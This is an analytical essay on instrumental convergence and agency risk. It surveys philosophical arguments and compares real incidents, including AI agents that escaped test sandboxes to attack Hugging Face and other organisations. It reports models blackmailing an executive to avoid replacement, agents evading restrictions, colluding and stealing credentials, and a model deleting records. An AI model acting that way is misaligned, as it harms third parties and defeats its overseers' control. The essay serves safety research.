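People hold an AI system more responsible for harm when it works out the means itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to make money, after which the system hacks bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how far each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100, and gave the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. When the user had also specified the hacking, a second group gave the AI 62 and the user 82. The AI's rating did not change significantly when it had chosen the goal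 as well as the means. However, these are opinions about a fictional crime, and the hacking would cause the same losses if the user had specified it.

### Small goals and short deadlines

Many goals are very different from playing as much chess as possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this system to improve its own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

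The calculation above supports him as long as interfering takes a lot of time. But suppose the converter with ten articles can disable the switch with one command, which takes as long as converting a tenth of an article. It now gains 0.5 articles by interfering and loses 0.1. A small goal reduces the gain from interfering, but not to zero, and greater skill and access reduce the time it takes. The program that had to copy a hospital's files by midnight also had a small goal with a deadline, but it still removed a block that someone might have put there on purpose.

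Carlsmith agrees that short-term objectives would probably help, since a system with such objectives gains little from deceptions that would benefit it only years later. His main doubts about relying on them are that people will want systems with long-term objectives to do long-term work, such as running factories and companies, and that developers who train a system on tasks with many steps may give it long-term objectives unintentionally. He adds that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

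His first doubt is about demand, and the case for short tasks is stronger than it may look. A firm can divide a year's work into many short tasks and have a person check the work between them, as it could with the article converter. The checks take time, though, and competitors may skip them. His second doubt is about what training produces, which nobody can settle by reflecting on goals in general.

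### Wanting power and going after it

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that certain things, such as resources, would help with most goals, and that intelligent systems are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow makes the same distinction. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

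Carlsmith had used almost the same example to defend the argument against the objection that most humans don't seem very interested in power. For most people, he says, the returns to starting a billion-dollar company are too low, but nearly anyone would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. So he and Gallow agree that whether someone seeks power depends on the drawbacks of getting it. They disagree about what to expect when a system is far more capable than a person. Getting power would seem to have fewer drawbacks for such a system, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something one doesn't want, so this assumes something about what the system wants. He is right up to a point, but some drawbacks hardly depend on wants. For example, a system that finds a weakness in a sandbox in a minute has more time left for any goal than one that needs a week.

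*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related objection that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The calculation above assumes that an action promotes a goal if it raises the expected amount achieved.

### Random desires

Gallow's main argument is mathematical. He disputes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed that a system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. Gallow grants that we should treat the system's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what the system would then probably do.

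He calls the system Sia. Her desires give each possible world W a number D(W), which is higher the better the world satisfies them. If P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing that she chooses action A, then the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

A random draw means that every world has the same expected value, that values above and below it are equally likely, and that each world's value is independent of the others. For any two actions A and B with different expected consequences, EU(A) − EU(B) is then as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia is as likely to prefer A as B, even if A is conquering the world and B is dancing the Macarena.

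With more than two options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow does find three biases.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance, if the values follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an action that could lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually near the middle and seldom the highest. Gallow sees no reason why gaining resources or improving one's own mind would leave less to chance. Improving one's mind may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what her improved self will choose.

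The second is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. If she adopts them, the outcome is new desires with a. If she doesn't, she gets whichever she prefers of two other outcomes, her current desires with a or her current desires with b. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first is highest a third of the time, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals.

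The third bias is towards actions that leave more choices open. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she waits unless today's is the best of the five, so she waits 80% of the time. Gallow shows that this bias can lead her to risk her life, even though it resembles a preference for power, or at least survival. Suppose the safe option ends the game, while playing Russian roulette gives her the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leaves more choices open, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

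He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. A bias can also make an action more likely without making it likely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

### How far Gallow's result reaches

The equal odds apply to any two actions in a single decision, or any two complete plans, but many plans can share a step. If ninety of a hundred equally likely plans begin with getting money, the system will begin by getting money 90% of the time. Gallow's third bias allows for this. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of a draft of his paper, he replied that having many plans after it may favor an early step, while being less predictable may count against it. He didn't know which effect would be larger in the case a commenter had described.

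The assumption that worlds have independent values is easier to doubt. A system whose goal is to win chess games will value a world with 1,001 wins about as much as one with 1,000, and both far more than a world with ten. Desires with this pattern make resources useful in a way that independent values don't. Gallow accepts that his distribution is the assumption to challenge, but asks which distribution people should use instead. That's a fair question, since the claim that "most goals" lead to power-seeking means little without a way to count goals.

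Developers don't draw goals at random, however. Gallow mentions but sets aside the possibility that a system trained for a task will probably want to do that task. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't assume a random draw. It concerns systems that are already planning in pursuit of a faulty objective, and it treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about them. Most of Gallow's mathematics therefore doesn't count against Carlsmith's version, but that version depends on evidence about training, which could point either way. Carlsmith notes that training will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that people can observe. A system might then learn never to consider such plans, or to avoid them only when someone could notice. He finds the first possible but "a delicate dance", because the system would have to ignore plans that it knows would work.

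### Agents with a motive and an opportunity

Carlsmith's own evidence is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek in rooms with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the doors, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Both teams had discovered that controlling resources helped. But the rooms contained little else to discover, and the researchers seem to have been testing whether players would learn to use tools, so they had no reason to discourage tool use.

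Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested a situation closer to Omohundro's example of a machine being switched off. The researchers gave 16 language models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email account. Emails in the account showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

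The researchers also tested the two possible motives separately. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, and so could the threat of replacement without such a conflict. Instrumental convergence predicts the first result. It fits the second less well, because a system that pursues only its goal loses nothing if its successor will pursue the same goal equally well. The models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back. The behaviour would be just as harmful in that case, but it would depend more on the models' training text than on any general logic of goals.

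The set-up makes the rates hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers placed the secret, the threat and the means of blackmail within a few emails of one another and left the model few other ways to keep its position, so the 96% rate does not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real (55.1%) than in runs where it stated that it was being tested (6.5%). This difference suggests that tests which models recognise as tests may make them look safer than they are, though a sceptic could take the whole exercise as role-play. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

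The blackmail required only one email and no planning beyond that afternoon. The study therefore tests the premises about goals and self-knowledge much more than the premises about skill and scale, which are needed to get from a harmful act to a catastrophe.

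## Harm done by programs and by agents

The blackmail experiment took place in a fictional company, so it had no real victims. Four real cases, two with conventional programs and two with language-model agents, can help check whether harm is associated with meeting the criteria for agency. Each case is well documented because something went wrong, so the four are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate how often either kind of software causes harm.

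### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a Cornell student named Robert Morris released a program onto the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how each copy of the program gathered information about its machine and network, used it to break into other machines, and copied itself onto them. According to the security company Radware, Morris said he only wanted to measure the size of the network.

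Much of the damage came from repeated infection. When the worm reached a machine that already had a copy, it infected the machine again one time in seven. A machine reached 70 more times would therefore acquire about ten extra copies, each of which would search for more machines to infect. Computers slowed down under the load, and some stopped working.

The worm spread to thousands of machines and disrupted work for many days. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) gives a round estimate of 10% of the internet, or roughly 6,000 machines. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computers. People feared at the time that it was secretly altering or destroying files, though Spafford notes that not everyone considered it destructive.

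Programmers ended the outbreak. A group at Berkeley published the first steps for halting the worm less than 12 hours after its discovery, and by the next evening people had a second remedy and repairs for the flaws it relied on. The advice spread slowly because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. The worm had several ways of getting into a machine, but Morris had written all of them before he released it, and it could not develop new ones.

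### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm, traces what happened on 1 August 2012 to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

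That code had originally counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, developers moved the count to another part of the router and did not retest the old code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's activation setting, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated the old code on that server, and the code kept sending small orders however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded the customers' orders as filled, but this information never reached the router.

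The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The trades also moved the prices of dozens of shares, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

The staff could have caught the error earlier. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned it, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the staff tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The trading ended only when Knight stopped the router from sending orders.

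An automatic limit could have ended it much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight accumulated positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

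The old code had once worked like a thermostat, comparing what it had done with a target and stopping when the two matched. In 2012 the system still held the size of the order, but that number no longer determined when the code stopped. The harm in this case came from the loss of something like a goal representation.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw didn't allow anyone to break in.

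METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat and found traces of one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The board appeared on 8 July, and the main attack began on the 11th. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th, for reasons METR could not determine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin stopping the runs. By then Hugging Face had made the intrusion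 public. OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

Accounts of the agents' motives have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded in August that most agents were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

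The agents' reasons also varied. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason they gave was to understand the scorer, but that others wanted solutions to particular tasks or shared credentials. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and gather information for the group, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded, which an agent concerned only with its own survival or score wouldn't do.

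All of this relies on reasoning that the agents wrote down, and METR's staff could read only a little of it. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in the reviewing agents' work and could not rule out that they had misled its staff. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR writes that any important removals are marked. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

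### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of these runs a model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

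Each incident involved a different model:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's own security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm.
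- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem.

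In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the company's records.

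The revision is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped in the original run, continued in most of the repeats, so its restraint may have been luck. These experiments are better evidence than a comparison of the three incidents, because they keep the model the same and change only what it sees. Anthropic ran them itself, but METR has agreed to carry out an independent investigation.

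### The four cases compared

The first four rows of the table are criteria for agency, and the last four are other features that could affect harm.

| | Morris worm | Knight's router | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | fixed by the author | fixed by developers | chosen by the model | chosen by the model |
| Goal representation | none | order size, no longer connected to stopping | prompt, and messages from other agents | prompt |
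| Persistence | of the process | of the process | of the goal, and of shared notes | of the goal, in runs of 10 to 34 hours |
| Adaptivity | fixed rules | fixed rules | new means | new means |
| Access | machines it could break into | stock exchanges, with Knight's permission | outside systems, despite restrictions | the open internet, by mistake |
| Speed | thousands of machines within days | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | several days | 10 to 34 hours per run |
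| Copying | copied itself | none | OpenAI started many agents, which shared methods | one package ran on 15 systems |
| Reversibility | machines recovered, lost work did not | permanent financial loss | credentials replaceable, copied data not | same, and some deleted records |

Overloaded computers, stolen credentials and financial losses are hard to rank against each other. But the worm disrupted far more machines than the agents are known to have entered, and Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, enough to endanger the firm. Both programs followed fixed rules and neither had a working goal representation, so a system can do great harm without meeting those criteria.

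Access, speed and copying better explain the size of the harm. If Knight's router had only printed its orders for a clerk, the error alone would not have caused any trades. On a single disconnected computer, the worm would have slowed down only that machine. The SEC says that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Access mattered in the agent cases too, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

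However, access sometimes depends on whether a system meets the criteria for agency. Knight gave its router access to the exchanges, and Anthropic's models had an open connection. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found ways around the restrictions, so their ability to find new means was part of the reason they could reach Hugging Face. The worm also entered machines without permission, but a person had worked out how beforehand.

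The number of agents probably also mattered. METR found that the agents on the board reached results none could have achieved alone, whereas each of Anthropic's models worked by itself. This suggests that communication between agents can add to the harm, though the two companies' tests also used different models, tasks and networks. Most of the safety researchers' lists leave out such communication.

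### Repeating an error or finding another way

The criteria for agency are more useful for explaining how the harm unfolded. Knight's router made one mistake millions of times, and the worm used the same few methods on every machine. Once people understood the error or the methods, they could apply the same repair everywhere. Finding the repair could still be hard, and Knight's staff made things worse while trying, but the router did nothing to counter their efforts.

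On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused. They blocked a route agents had used to gain extra privileges and removed exposed credentials. They later rebuilt the affected system, which also erased an earlier message board. But by 8 July, agents had regained internet access by another route and set up a new board.

This is the closest the four cases come to a test of adaptivity, since people put an obstacle in the agents' way and the agents found another path. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded the model for some of its attempts to probe its surroundings, so the model may have started the July tests already inclined to look for such paths. Training and adaptation at run time could both have contributed, and the published evidence doesn't separate their effects.

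The model's persistence in pursuing its goal mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI reports that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Readable goals did little to prevent the harm. Anyone could have read the prompts in both agent cases, and neither developer had asked for an attack on a real organisation. The instructions for ExploitGym told the agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI's agents also took on goals from one another. One paused because it recognised that its task didn't cover real systems at Hugging Face, but another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

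Adaptivity can also limit harm because a system that responds to new information may stop when it learns that its target is real. Opus 4.7 responded this way to clues about authorisation, at least in the repeated runs. Knight's router could have stopped by itself only if someone had written a check in advance.

People's failure to notice the problem in time had little to do with whether the software was an agent. Knight's staff didn't act on 97 emails, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents were slower than Knight's router, which gave people more time to intervene, but this helped little while nobody knew about the attack.

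Both agent cases came from tests in which developers had asked models to break into computers and had turned off some of the usual safeguards. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do while handling refunds or converting articles, but better evidence about what happens after someone closes a route an agent has been using. A person would have had to write and release a new worm to get past the repairs of November 1988, whereas the agents in July 2026 found a new route themselves within three days.

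## Whether software agents are an early stage of dangerous agency

The agents that got back onto the internet within three days were still a long way from taking power from humanity. But some researchers think such agents differ from a catastrophic system mainly in degree. They claim that software built to act independently already has, to a small extent, the properties that would make a far more capable system dangerous, and that ordinary development strengthens those properties.

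The claim concerns a succession of products, not one program that grows. A refund agent will go on handling refunds until the firm replaces it, but each replacement may have more access, longer tasks and fewer people checking its work. The claim has three premises:

- the properties come in degrees;
- users and firms gain by increasing them;
- no new kind of property has to appear on the way to a dangerous system.

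### Small increases

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats agency as a matter of degree. Its example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world. Software can gain ways to act a little at a time. A firm could raise its refund agent's payment limit from £100 to £200, give the agent another tool, and later let it work on a complaint for a day instead of a minute.

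Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, accepts that agency comes in degrees, but only above a minimum. To count as an agent, a system needs at least some perception, intent, constraint and feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in its situation. This minimum is compatible with the claim that software agents are an early stage of dangerous agency, because that claim is about systems that are already agents, and Ferreira counts a coding agent as one.

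He also says that most current agents can't judge for themselves whether anything needs doing. They wait for a request, an event or a schedule. In his example, a personal assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, some family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It should normally raise the warning first, but not if the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital.

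Ferreira treats this property as a matter of degree. A developer could already approximate it by asking a language model every few minutes whether anything needs attention. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it, because the dangerous planner he describes may have no objective until someone supplies one.

An agent can also show a new kind of behaviour without gaining a new kind of property. The article converter has a 5% chance of being switched off, and disabling the switch means converting 20 fewer articles. Disabling it therefore raises the expected number of converted articles only if the task contains more than 400. The converter should leave the switch alone when it has 390 articles and disable it when it has 410. Real systems are unlikely to calculate so exactly, but the example supports the premise that no new property is needed. It also suggests that a firm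 could gradually lengthen its agents' tasks and see nothing wrong until their behaviour changed.

### How much work people hand over

Firms have a reason to give agents more independence, because approving each step takes a person's time. OpenAI found that agent working days per researcher rose more than tenfold, which suggests that people hand over more work when they can. But this was an AI company studying its own staff, who are not typical users.

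The count also doesn't measure how much power people hand over with the work. A firm could give its refund agent ten times as many complaints and still have a clerk approve every payment. The count therefore gives some support to the premise that people want to delegate more, but less to the claim that they are removing limits.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that the limits will also disappear. It argues that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems, because those who hold back may lose customers or a military advantage. It adds that developers tend to see their own work as good, which makes the risks easier to dismiss.

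Companies can resist this pressure, at least for a while. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the model kept testing the limits of its sandbox, and Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day it found the first signs of a break-in. But both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and a competitor that had not had such an incident would have less reason to stop.

### The agents that stayed harmless

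The history of software agents is the best argument against the claim. By the late 1990s, researchers had built agents that ran continuously, sensed and acted, represented their goals and planned at run time. NASA's Remote Agent did most of this on a spacecraft. There was also money in making such agents more capable, if Ovum's forecast of a $3.5 billion market was anywhere near right. Yet they did not develop into anything dangerous. (Viruses and worms did harm, but their authors had designed them to spread.)

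Foster describes researchers' attempt to give agents more power by combining them with grids, which are networks through which institutions share computers. Grids could share resources securely but could not make many decisions, and agents had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Little came of the idea for two decades, because grids carried out predefined policies and agents could reason flexibly only in narrow domains.

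In Foster's account, the missing ability came from foundation models, which by themselves have no goals and take no action. So the main advance towards capable agents came from systems that weren't agents. Someone looking for early signs of danger in 2005 would have missed this advance by watching only agents.

This refutes the claim that independent software becomes dangerous just by becoming more independent, but not the claim that autonomy and ability matter together. Danger could be roughly modeled as autonomy multiplied by ability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A 1990s agent with autonomy 0.5 and ability 0.01 would score 0.005, as would a bare language model with autonomy 0.01 and ability 0.5. Putting the model in the agent's loop would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, fifty times as much. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two harmless lines of development could produce a dangerous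 combination.

There is some evidence that the two combine in this way. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer, more capable one sometimes looked for a way out. OpenAI also trained the newer model differently, so the change in behavior may not be due to capability alone.

Harm doesn't always require both autonomy and ability. Knight Capital's router had almost no ability beyond sending orders, and a model that only answers questions could help someone design a weapon. Both matter for harm that continues when people try to stop it, because the system has to notice their efforts and find a way around them. On this evidence, the agents of the 1990s were not an early stage of dangerous agency, but language-model agents may be. Developers now train the model and build the loop together, and often reward the model for completing tasks, so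 ordinary development can increase both autonomy and ability.

### Services with limits

Some researchers accept this danger but think people can have capable AI without it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that AI should consist of many services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well, but it doesn't need to plan for the future. Drexler argues that making the system better and cheaper would remove any computation its components spent on other things, such as planning world domination.

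Drexler also disputes the premise that firms gain by making systems ever more independent. Customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and he thinks services could do all of this and also develop new services, so a general agent that rewrites itself would add risk but little value. He expects armies and companies to hand over tactical control, where speed matters, but sees much less reason for them to hand over strategic decisions. Strategic decisions can wait while a person evaluates the machine's advice, and mistakes in them do more harm.

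*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. One general model can translate a letter, repair a program and handle a refund, and its limits come mostly from the harness. The refund agent that stops after twenty rounds is close to a service in Drexler's sense, but a programmer can remove that limit by deleting a few words of code.

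Limits can also fail without anyone removing them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a task with a definite end, but they got past the limits on their resources. Giving an agent a finite task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its other limits.

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also grants that powerful services would make such agents easier to build, and thinks someone probably will build one unless others prevent it. For example, a person who wants money could ask for an agent that earns as much as possible. His argument better supports the claim that society doesn't need open-ended agents than the prediction that nobody will build them.

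### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety case for the system's central part, the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The Predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them and their goals. Its training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

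Their main result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors with the same training score, whatever that score is, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

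Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has twenty steps, and the Predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves all twenty is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a single gap in the training data could cause all twenty errors at once, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise every relevant hazard. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for steering events. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

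### Putting the predictor in a loop

A user could turn such a system into an agent with a few lines of code. The code would repeatedly ask the system what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carry out that action, and add the result to the next question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this possibility. Developers have already done much the same with language models, which also began as systems that only predicted text.

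The proposed defence is to apply the guardrail to the loop's questions and actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold, the code around the Predictor, that receives a goal and proposes installing a software patch. The system compares the predicted consequences with safety limits, then either installs the patch, asks a person or refuses. This works only if whoever runs the loop keeps the guardrail, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also calls for laws and treaties.

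The designers want to build agents too. Bengio said in an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, that he believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero says that it is currently researching agentic extensions, and that the published safety case doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

Scientist AI probably wouldn't prevent agents from existing, but it could make them easier to oversee. In a language-model agent, nobody can confirm that the behaviour follows from the written goal. In the proposed design, the goal would be in code that people can audit, and the Predictor would have no stake in the result. The written goal could still cause trouble. A scaffold that always chose the action most likely to get 100,000 articles converted might disable the off switch unless the guardrail counted that as harm.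 Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory, and who worry that it will arrive too late to compete with the leading models.

### Observations that would count for each side

If the early-stage claim is right, agents will try to get around limits more often as models become more capable, even when their tools, permissions and instructions stay the same. Developers could test this by running successive models in the same harness, with the same obstacles, and counting the attempts. A steady rise would support the claim, especially if it appeared in models that had never been rewarded for getting past obstacles. The claim would be weakened if the rate stayed flat or fell over several generations while the models completed much harder tasks. A fall would be convincing only if it also appeared in records of ordinary use, since models may behave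 better when they recognise a test.

If Drexler is right, firms should choose bounded services when these do the same work as well and as cheaply, and keep strategic decisions for people. It would count against him if firms with that choice still paid for agents with open-ended goals, or routinely removed spending limits and approval steps. For Scientist AI, researchers would first need to establish whether a Predictor trained this way can compete with ordinary models. They should then compare two agents with the same goal, tools and ability, one built on the Predictor and the other on an ordinary language model. If the agent built on the Predictor tried to get around its limits just as often, moving the goal out of the model would have done little to make the agent safer.
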